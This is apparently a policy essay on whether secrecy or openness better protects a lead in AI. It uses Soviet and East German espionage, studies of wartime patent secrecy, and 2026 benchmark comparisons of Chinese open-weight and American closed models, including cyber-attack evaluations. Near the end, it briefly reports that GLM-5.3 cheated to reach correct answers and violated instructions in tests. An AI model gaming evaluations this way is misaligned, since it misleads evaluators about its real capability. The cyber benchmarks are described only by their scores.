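The first and second generations of Soviet Ryad computers each came seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated, so copying let the Soviets keep pace with IBM but not gain on it. When the lag stays the same and the leader speeds up, the gap in capability widens, and the CIA wrote that rapid Western and Japanese advances had "overwhelmed" Soviet progress. The CIA thought the Soviets had enough computers for their most important military and civilian projects, but ordinary factories and offices went short.

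### What the Farewell documents revealed

The Soviets were collecting much more than computers. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence called Farewell, began handing over some 4,000 KGB documents about the collection of Western technology. Gus Weiss, who worked on the American response as a White House official, says in *The Farewell Dossier* that the KGB's technology branch had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its collection requirements.

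The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gave a lower success rate for the Soviet military programme as a whole, with roughly a third of its requests met each year. The programme still obtained about 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment annually. Soviet military researchers used about half the equipment and a fifth of the documents, which is the closest available measure of absorption.

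Some individual savings were large. The Soviets estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them five years of development. Such savings did not necessarily produce weapons sooner. The Defense Department found that the basic time needed to field an advanced Soviet weapon stayed about the same, but the weapons got better and some researchers were freed for other work. The department's savings figures came from Soviet managers, who tended to inflate them, and the department was arguing for tighter controls. It still judged the figures conservative.

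Weiss also writes that, at his suggestion, the CIA used the KGB's list of technology it wanted to arrange for Soviet buyers to receive doctored goods, including flawed computer chips and turbines. He thought the plan would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything they had stolen. A government that downloads a published AI model has less reason to fear this kind of sabotage, because thousands of other people use the same model.

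### Why copying did not close the gap

One explanation for the persistent lag is that the Soviets could copy a design more easily than they could manufacture it. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a finished factory in Yerevan for a type of computer memory, with documentation detailed enough to build duplicates. The company stopped making that type of memory itself the same year. The factory was rated to make 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA's source blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

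Low production also made it harder for the Soviets to improve their chipmaking. American chip companies said that making very large numbers of chips had quickly shown them which steps caused defects. By the CIA's rough estimate, the Soviets were making between a hundred and a thousand times fewer microprocessors than the non-Communist world, so they had fewer chances to learn.

Others put more weight on how the Soviet Union organised its research. The CIA blamed rigid planning, production quotas that put quantity ahead of quality, managers with no reason to take risks, and design institutes that worked apart from the factories. It also blamed extraordinary secrecy, which led researchers to duplicate work they didn't know others were doing. This is good evidence for part of Zuckerberg's argument, since it shows a closed rival slowing itself down.

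Export controls may have contributed too. In 1974 the Nixon administration let Communist countries buy more powerful computers but barred the largest ones. According to Weiss, the Soviets never obtained the designs for a supercomputer and could not build one on their own. But he says they were already more than a decade behind in computing at the start of the 1970s, so the 1974 rule may have preserved the gap but could not have created it.

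Finally, a follower that waits for a product to appear before copying it chooses to lag behind. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* reported that the first generation of Soviet copies was also at least three years behind the Soviets' own schedule. Without copying, the Soviets might have fallen further behind, or they might have done better with designs suited to their own factories.

If central planning and secrecy were the main reasons Soviet computing fell behind, the lesson hardly applies to Chinese AI companies that compete with one another and publish their models. If the main reason was a shortage of advanced manufacturing, the lesson is more relevant, because chips are those companies' main weakness.

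### What American science gave away

In 1982 a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, considered whether America should restrict the publication of university research to keep it from the Soviets. In its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel agreed that the Soviets were acquiring a great deal of American technology with military uses, but found that very little of it came from universities and open scientific communication. The intelligence agencies gave the panel secret briefings but could not point to any specific damage to national security from information obtained from academic sources.

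The panel was careful about how much this proved. It divided technology transfer into four steps: a rival tries to get information, gets it, absorbs it into its own technology, and becomes militarily stronger as a result. The panel had plenty of evidence that the Soviets tried to get information, some evidence of what they got, and only fragments on whether they absorbed it or became stronger as a result. The government committee responsible for collecting such evidence had been given that job only in late 1981.

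The Defense Department reported in 1985 that about 90% of the documents the Soviets acquired each year were unclassified. It called material from NASA and its contractors the Soviets' most important unclassified source on aerospace. The number of American universities on Soviet target lists had grown from about 20 to more than 60. But the overt and academic collectors, who met about a fifth of the programme's completed requests, supplied only about 5% of what the Soviets judged most significant. These figures are compatible with the panel's conclusion if most of the valuable open material was engineering documents, which universities produce few of.

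For research, the panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. Controls would slow American science, it argued, and could not protect information for long against a determined rival with many other ways of getting it. Zuckerberg's letter makes nearly the same argument. The panel would nonetheless have considered restrictions on research that met all of these conditions:

- the technology is developing rapidly and soon finds applications;
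- it has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- America is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Methods for training the best AI models would probably meet the first two conditions. Whether they meet the third depends on how capable the models are. The fourth is the biggest problem for supporters of secrecy in 2026, because Chinese laboratories publish strong methods and models of their own. A model well ahead of anything available elsewhere could meet it until a rival caught up.

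President Reagan's administration largely accepted the panel's advice. In 1985 it issued NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which said that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research, the government was to classify it, ideally before awarding the money. The directive made an exception for restrictions under existing statutes, and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned scientists at the time that it left a loophole.

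The directive offers limited support for publishing frontier models. It covers federally funded research at universities and laboratories, and defines fundamental research as work whose results people ordinarily publish. That definition explicitly excludes proprietary research, industrial development and production, and therefore a company's training methods. America kept its scientific lead under this policy, but it already had the lead, and we can't compare the outcome with what would have happened if university research had been closed.

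### Stolen plans and stolen weights

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, by the security scholars Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2018), argues that modern weapons are so complex that copying them no longer saves time or money. It contrasts Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, with present-day China, which has struggled to produce fighters as good as America's.

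The Gillis' main example is the jet engine. They wrote in The Washington Post that China had failed to make engines reliable and powerful enough for its newest fighters because it had not mastered the materials and manufacturing processes, in which tiny deviations matter. But they accept that a country stuck in the last stage of development might gain a great deal from one stolen technique, since engineers on the American F-117 estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost. Horowitz and Pasandideh replied to the Gillis in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), which also includes the Gillis' response.

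The argument does not carry over to model weights. A copied file behaves like the original, as IBM's software did on a Ryad machine, so nothing would degrade the copy the way Soviet metal degraded copied products. Stolen weights would still become outdated, because the developer keeps building newer models after the theft. The Soviets needed seven or eight years to turn an IBM design into a delivered machine. A spy with a copy of the weights could have the model running in days, and how far he lagged behind the developer would depend mostly on how often he could steal.

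Know-how for training AI models is closer to know-how for building jet engines. The Corson panel observed that papers generally do not capture experimental know-how, which people pick up by taking part in the research. Someone who has trained very large models knows which data to leave out and what to do when a run goes wrong. But much of the recipe is code, which can be copied as easily as weights, and some insights are short enough to explain in one conversation. Aschenbrenner's fear of leaks depends on the most valuable insights being that easy to explain.

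Soviet computer engineers were years behind, but the best Chinese laboratories are close enough to the frontier to recognise a useful trick and use it. They are more like the country in the Gillis' exception, which is stuck on the last 10%, so America should not count on them having the absorption problems that protected it from the Soviets.

If a rival cannot use a method without years of practice, theft and publication both do less damage, so this difficulty does not by itself favour either side of the debate. Publication still helps the rival more than theft does, because everyone in the country can work on the material openly. Kurchatov had to disguise American results as his own hunches, but he could have given copies to the whole institute if America had published them.

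### Three cases from one rivalry

All three cases involve the same two countries, and America started ahead in each. Other cases would make copying look more effective. Weiss himself mentions that the Soviets copied the American B-29 bomber and a Rolls-Royce jet engine, which later powered the MiG-15 fighter. In 1988 the Pentagon was still warning that acquired Western technology was helping the Soviets rapidly close the gap in weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*.

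America kept its monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years despite the spies in its programme, so a programme that has been infiltrated can still have a lead worth protecting. In the Ryad programme, the Soviet bloc successfully copied Western computers for two decades and still remained behind. These cases don't show how often a lead survives spying or copying, or whether America would have kept a longer lead in science by publishing less. Answering those questions requires comparisons across many industries, such as those made possible by East Germany's unusually complete espionage records.

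## Statistical studies of espionage and secrecy in earlier technologies

East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept an electronic log of the scientific and technical material that its informants sent from the West, and the log survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, with dates, informants' code names and keywords. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the log to estimate how much spying helped East German industry catch up with West Germany.

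### What East German spying was worth

The two economists matched 151,627 of the items to 16 industrial sectors. They then tested whether West Germany's lead in a sector shrank more in the three years after spies delivered a lot of material about it. They measured the lead in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. The comparison allowed for each sector's usual trend, events that affected every sector at once, the size of the gap at the start, and differences in patenting, which they used as a proxy for each country's own research.

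West Germany's productivity lead shrank more where East Germany spied more. In an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) found that an extra 1.4 items of intelligence per million euros of output (one standard deviation) narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. The 2020 article concludes that without spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version put West German productivity 189% above East German productivity in 1989, so East Germany stood at about 35% of the West German level. A 13.3% reduction would have left it at about 30%. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the return from spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

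After two decades of very productive spying, East Germany was still at about a third of West Germany's level. The spies sent more material about computers and electronics than about anything else, but West Germany's lead in that sector was still 416% in 1989. The 2017 version estimates that the lead would have been 562% without the spying.

Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality items, which favours guarding a few secrets very closely, as Aschenbrenner proposes. The gain was also particularly large in sectors that were already close to the West German frontier, which suggests that a leader has more to lose from espionage when its rival is close behind.

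East Germany's Stasi might have sent its spies into sectors that were about to catch up anyway. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson separately examined material from informants who had been in place since 1970, because the Stasi could not easily move them to newly favoured sectors. They also examined what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate. They then compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which received none of the stolen material, and found no similar narrowing of the gap.

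The study's main weakness is that it covers only 16 sectors. In the online appendix, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis with non-overlapping three-year periods. Their preferred estimate then had a p-value of 0.05, which means a result this strong would turn up about one time in twenty if spying had no effect. Two simpler versions had p-values of 0.26 and 0.41. For output per worker, the main estimate had a p-value of 0.125.

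The size of the overall effect is also less certain than the 13.3% suggests. The 2017 version estimated that West Germany's 189% lead would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger without spying, or about 2% on the measure used in the 2020 article. Yet the estimated effect of extra information on output per worker is the same in both versions. There is fairly good evidence that spying helped, but not of how much it helped.

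Although East Germany's spying succeeded, the 2017 version of Glitz and Meyersson's study found that it tended to crowd out the country's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis had judged the programme a failure because its secretive methods clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson disagree with her about the overall result, but their finding supports part of her explanation. A country that relies on theft may therefore weaken the research it needs to take the lead.

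### What theft costs the victim

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines how spying affects the companies targeted. It covers 164 publicly disclosed cases of spying on American firms between 1995 and 2024, 80% of which benefited China, and compares the firms' accounts before and after each incident. Revenue and research spending both fell by roughly 40% within five years, and the effects lasted up to a decade.

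The best evidence that theft caused the decline is that firms suffered no similar decline when the attempt failed. At the paint company Valspar, for example, a technical director downloaded trade secrets but was arrested before he could deliver them. However, the sample contains only detected incidents, and many companies never discover that spies have stolen from them. Cases that reach a prosecutor may well be worse than average.

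The national figures are less conclusive. American exports in the affected industries fell by 40% over ten years, but Chinese exports rose even in industries where the spying had failed, so it is hard to say what would have happened without it. Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that China gained a larger share of the world market.

If these results are right, theft helps the follower catch up and also slows the leader by leaving it less money for research. This strengthens the case for security. It is also a problem for openness, because a company that gives its technology away could lose revenue in the same way unless, like Meta, it earns most of its money elsewhere.

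Revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli think this is because theft does the most harm when a firm depends on an established technology. A leading AI laboratory replaces its models every few months, so it might recover faster.

They also found hardly any signs that firms became more secretive after a theft. The firms kept patenting with foreign inventors and hiring Chinese graduates with advanced technical degrees. A case in which the government imposed secrecy helps show how it affects research.

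### American secrecy orders in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Those who disobeyed risked a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one application in 25 and inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for a few months.

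Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to study the effects of secrecy. He first checked whether the orders had kept the inventions hidden. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents, and traced their use in other patents and in the books scanned by Google. Use of the stems from secret patents showed no unusual growth before 1945. It jumped that year and stayed higher for at least ten years.

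This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of print. It does not show whether the orders kept foreign spies from learning about the inventions, because spies don't usually publish what they steal. Gross also left out the patents from the Manhattan Project, which Soviet agents had penetrated.

Secrecy harmed some of the inventors. Gross compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications that the government had made secret. After adjusting for prewar records, a firm whose applications in a field had all been made secret was about 27 percentage points (standard error 9) less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none made secret. The difference was still 25 points in the late 1950s.

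Small firms accounted for most of this effect. Among firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the difference in 1946–50 was 67 points, while large firms showed no clear effect. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks a real fall in research is more likely, because large firms would have found it easier than small ones to switch to trade secrets.

Long secrecy also seems to have deprived the country of a round of inventions by others that would have built on the hidden ones. Among patents from firms and inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945, which spent less time under secrecy, were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the difference between those years in ordinary patents. The difference showed up mainly in citing patents filed three or four years later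 and then faded, so researchers eventually returned to the hidden ideas.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms. Terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were as common as terms from other patents.

Companies with government research contracts were an exception, as secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to their patents. These contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention with trustworthy people who needed it, especially military suppliers. Gross does not show that this explains the difference, and contractors differed from other firms in many ways. But the result is consistent with the idea that secrecy does less harm when the people most likely to build on an invention are allowed to know about it. American AI laboratories lack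 that benefit because they keep their methods from one another as well as from China.

The study's chief weakness is that officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Comparing inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods reduces this problem if the officials' standards stayed the same throughout the war, and Gross found little sign that they changed. Patents also did not include printed lists of citations until 1947, so the earliest follow-on work is missing from part of his evidence.

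He also does not estimate how much secrecy slowed the country as a whole. That effect may have been small, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

### Scientists cut off from foreign research

A country can also lose access to other countries' discoveries. The First World War separated Allied scientists from their colleagues in Germany and the other Central Powers, and a boycott kept them apart for years afterwards. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger used this break to measure how much scientists depend on the best work from abroad in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018).

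Scientists who cite the latest important research tend to write influential papers, but that doesn't prove that reading it makes them better. The three economists explain in a column for VoxEU that the best scientists may simply cite each other, as the physicists of the quantum revolution did. So they compared scientists who had relied on frontier research from abroad with those who had relied on frontier research from home. The war disrupted both groups, but only the first lost much of its source material.

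The first group's work suffered more. Its members introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer of their new terms later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues found that productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. The most prolific scientists suffered the largest absolute declines.

The comparison is valid only if the war did not harm the first group in some other way. For example, a field that depended on German discoveries might also have depended on German instruments or chemicals. Another limitation is that the study is about basic science, where results take years to reach industry.

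This result supports arguments on both sides of the AI debate. It suggests that a general retreat into secrecy would slow everyone, because science suffers when countries stop sharing. It also suggests that a country could hurt a rival by withholding the top 1% of research, since losing access to that work does so much damage. The country withholding it would avoid this particular loss as long as it could still read what others publish. In 1914, by contrast, scientists on both sides lost access at once.

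### France and open-source software

In 2012 France told its government agencies to favour open-source software over proprietary products, mainly to save money. Frank Nagle studied this policy in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (2019), which describes it as a requirement. ESP Wiki's *Harvard 2019 study on government technology policy effects* instead calls the document a series of guidelines signed by the prime minister.

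Nagle compared the change in France with the change in the rest of the European Union over the same period. He also used a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other countries that resembled France before the policy. He estimates that the policy produced nearly 600,000 additional open-source contributions a year from France.

Only one country adopted the policy, so anything else that happened to French software at about the same time could distort the result. The number of contributions is also a poor measure of their value, since a corrected typo and a major new feature might each count as one.

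The study supports Zuckerberg's belief that openness can attract work from outside a single company. The French government created demand for open software, and French programmers responded, without the government having to publish anything important of its own. But programmers in every other country could also use the new code, so the study gives no reason to think that France gained a head start.

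### Can the gains and losses be compared?

These studies agree that espionage can benefit the side that spies without closing the gap with its rival, and that secrecy can slow the side that imposes it. They do not show which effect is larger, because they measure outcomes in different units (productivity gaps, citations and software contributions).

The East German figures allow a rough calculation. On a logarithmic scale, which suits anything that grows by percentages, the 2020 estimate implies that spying made the gap about 12% smaller than it would otherwise have been. If progress is steady, spying also shortened the lag by about 12%. Under the formula that multiplies pace by lag, security that stopped all theft would widen the gap in capability only if it slowed the leader by less than 12%. Aschenbrenner guesses that security would slow the leader by 10%, which would make it barely worthwhile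 by this measure. With the 2017 estimate, the limit falls to about 2%, so security that slowed America by 10% would shrink its lead in capability, though it would still lengthen its lead in time.

That calculation compares a closed country that is losing secrets to spies with the same country after it has tightened security. None of these studies estimates what would have happened if West German companies had published everything, or finds that openness makes a whole country's research 1.33 or 2.33 times as fast, the kind of speed-up that the earlier illustrations required.

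### Why the estimates do not carry over to AI

AI develops much faster than the industries in these studies did. In November 1986 the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered relevant material between May and September 1988, but it only partly filled the order. That wait of 18 to 22 months is longer than the entire lead that DeepSeek had to make up in Amodei's account. Glitz and Meyersson found smaller effects from espionage over one year than over three, as expected if factories need time to use what they receive. A stolen AI method would probably be worthless if it took three years to put into use.

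The speed of AI development also affects how much secrecy hinders research, though it is hard to say in which direction. A laboratory that hides a method for six months restricts others much less than a government that hides a patent for five years. But six months is a long time in AI, and researchers elsewhere could spend much of it on work that the hidden method would have made unnecessary.

Another difference is that only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, whereas Glitz and Meyersson averaged over thousands of informants' reports and 16 sectors. Even in their data, most of the gain came from a few items. With so few AI companies, a single theft could matter far more than the average, or hardly at all. The large firms in Gross's study seem to have coped with secrecy fairly well, which is mildly reassuring about the big AI laboratories. Start-ups and university researchers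 are more like the small firms he studied, and a rule against publishing could harm them more.

Finally, stolen model weights are ready to run, whereas Carl Zeiss Jena still had to learn to make the chip after the Stasi obtained a sample. This difference, and Chinese laboratories' closeness to the frontier, could make theft more valuable than the East German figures suggest. But East Germany turned to spying largely because Western embargoes had closed off other ways to get technology, while Chinese laboratories still have several. Theft then adds less, as in Commey's model, and how much less depends on how far behind a rival would be if it used only those other ways.

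## Measured gaps between open and closed models, and between American and Chinese ones

By late 2026 several organisations had estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and most estimates fell between three and eight months. People often treat these estimates as the gap between Chinese and American models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

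### Open against closed, and China against America

A few scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index show that the gap between open and closed models can differ from the gap between American and Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes the index from many tests.

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| American | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026): 159.4 | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025): 140.8 |
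| Chinese | Qwen 3.6 Plus (March 2026): 149.1 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026): 151.6 |

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150.0. Both models are American, so the nine-point gap between them doesn't reflect a difference between the US and China. OpenAI chose to openly release a model that it had trained with about a thirteenth as much computing power as GPT-5, if Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right. In China, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scores higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, so an open model isn't necessarily weak.

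A 2026 estimate that puts open models four months behind closed ones mainly compares Chinese developers with American ones, whereas in 2024 the comparison was largely between American companies. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match OpenAI's GPT-4 on the WeirdML benchmark. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the first really capable open reasoning model. It came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview but did not match it.

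### From test scores to months

The simplest way to measure a lag is to count the months between an open model's release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen tests. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

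Kimi K2.6 shows how much depends on the rule. It came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.60 on Epoch's index. Two closed models are close to it:

- GPT-5, from 7 August 2025, scored 150.00.
- Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scored 153.45.

Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro. The open models' lag is five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to pass that score, which came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6. It is 8.4 months if measured from GPT-5, which was 256 days old when Kimi K2.6 appeared. Both estimates are defensible, because closed developers went from GPT-5's score to Gemini 3 Pro's without releasing anything in between.

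The lag also grows every day until a better open model arrives. If none had appeared by 28 May, Kimi K2.6's five-month lag would have grown to more than six months. Epoch therefore averages the daily lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

Epoch's estimate of the lag between open and closed models allows for errors in the scores. Epoch repeatedly resamples the test results, recalculates its index each time, and treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. Under this rule the average lag in 2026 was four months. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average rose to six months. The 5% rule favours the open model when scores are uncertain, so noisier scores tend to produce a shorter lag.

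Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months may be real, but it is smaller than the two-month difference between Epoch's estimates under different rules.

Epoch also measures the gap in points. It averaged 8 in 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. At that pace, a gap of eight points amounts to a lag of a little over eight months. The lenient rule and the jumps between models explain at least part of why this is longer than Epoch's estimate of four months. Readers who see only the four-month figure will probably underestimate how much stronger the closed models are.

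### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs its own tests. It treats models like students sitting an exam and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

**probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)**

Here σ (sigma) is an S-shaped function that gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then puts abilities on a scale where every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

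CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, at 800 and the closed GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the frontier.

DeepSeek reported that its model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were not public. DeepSeek's model did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a non-public test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46% and 79%.

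GLM-5.2 also appeared closer to the leading American models in Zhipu's comparison than in CAISI's. Zhipu placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, which would put it about two months behind at most. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On PortBench it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Zhipu named. It did better on cyber tasks, where CAISI judged it similar to Opus 4.6 and so four months behind.

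Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same two Chinese models on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports a headline lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months UK AISI measured through most of 2025. The institute used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks that a model had to break into step by step. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

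GLM-5.2 was four months behind the cyber frontier on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated network. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on the network must therefore be more than seven months, which is outside the headline range. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

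| Model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | simulated network (UK AISI) | more than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | five subjects (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | cyber tests (CAISI) | 4 months |
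| GLM-5.2 | short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | all subjects (CAISI) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | simulated network (UK AISI) | almost 7 months |

The lag tends to be shortest on well-known public tests, especially those the developer chose. It is longer on unpublished tests and on long tasks where a model has to plan and recover from mistakes.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Rogin and Frankel reported that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, six points above GLM-5.2 and three below the best closed American model. Artificial Analysis revises its index as models improve, so this score can be compared only with others from the same version.

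A week later, the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI published very different results in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models.

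The institutes also used ExploitBench, in which a model gets a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Models earn partial credit for incomplete attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best American models achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

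A model can be three points behind on a broad index and still fail completely at the hardest part of a task that matters to governments. An average over many tests hides such a failure, particularly when some of the tests have become easy for every leading model. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the uneven results, and Moonshot faces accusations of distilling American models. But a developer that put less effort into hacking skills could produce much the same pattern.

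The cyber assessment was preliminary, and it used fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Small differences in set-up also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. That 2.6-point difference is much smaller than the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American average.

### Did Zhipu catch up in five months?

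In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models. In the foreword, the committees' chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

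On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) says that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at all of them.

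The chairmen also cite NIST for a different claim, that GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which NIST's CAISI said on 17 September. That ranks GLM-5.3 only against other open-weight models and does not show that it matches Mythos Preview.

The "five months" is approximate, because Fasano and colleagues counted back from the date of their own post. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The gap between the announcements was therefore about four months, and the gap to the planned release of the weights was slightly longer.

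Zhipu's own figures do not contradict Anthropic's result, although the two companies have opposite commercial interests. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Zhipu's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. The two models were about equal at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%). Mythos 5 was well ahead at exploiting them, scoring 78.0% on ExploitBench against 54.4% and completing 247 attack tasks against 130 in a six-hour test. GLM-5.3 may have matched the American model from April, but it was still behind the American frontier in August.

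Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a less dramatic estimate. On Epoch's combined cyber index, published in October, GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By that measure, the six-month assumption that the committees reject was still about right.

GLM-5.3's scores may overstate its skill if it reached correct answers by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at multistage attacks in tests by Irregular but violated instructions in separate evaluations. However, Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws, so at least some of its skill is real.

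### What the measurements leave out

All of these estimates date a model from when its developer releases it or lets outsiders test it. Epoch warns that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so its figures may understate the real gap. If an American laboratory uses a model internally for three months before launch and a Chinese laboratory launches as soon as its model is ready, a measured lag of five months is really eight. Chinese laboratories also hold models back, though in Zhipu's case only for a couple of weeks. Nobody outside the companies knows how the two delays compare, which is a serious omission for a government that cares about what its rival can do in secret.

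Public tests probably also overstate how capable open models are. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured gap of four months would then really be nearly eight, about what CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

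Other errors can make the gap look bigger. People who run private tests often rent open models from outside hosts, whose versions may be worse than the originals. CAISI avoided this problem when testing DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running the weights itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' own results. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models, because it did not try to tune its set-up to them.

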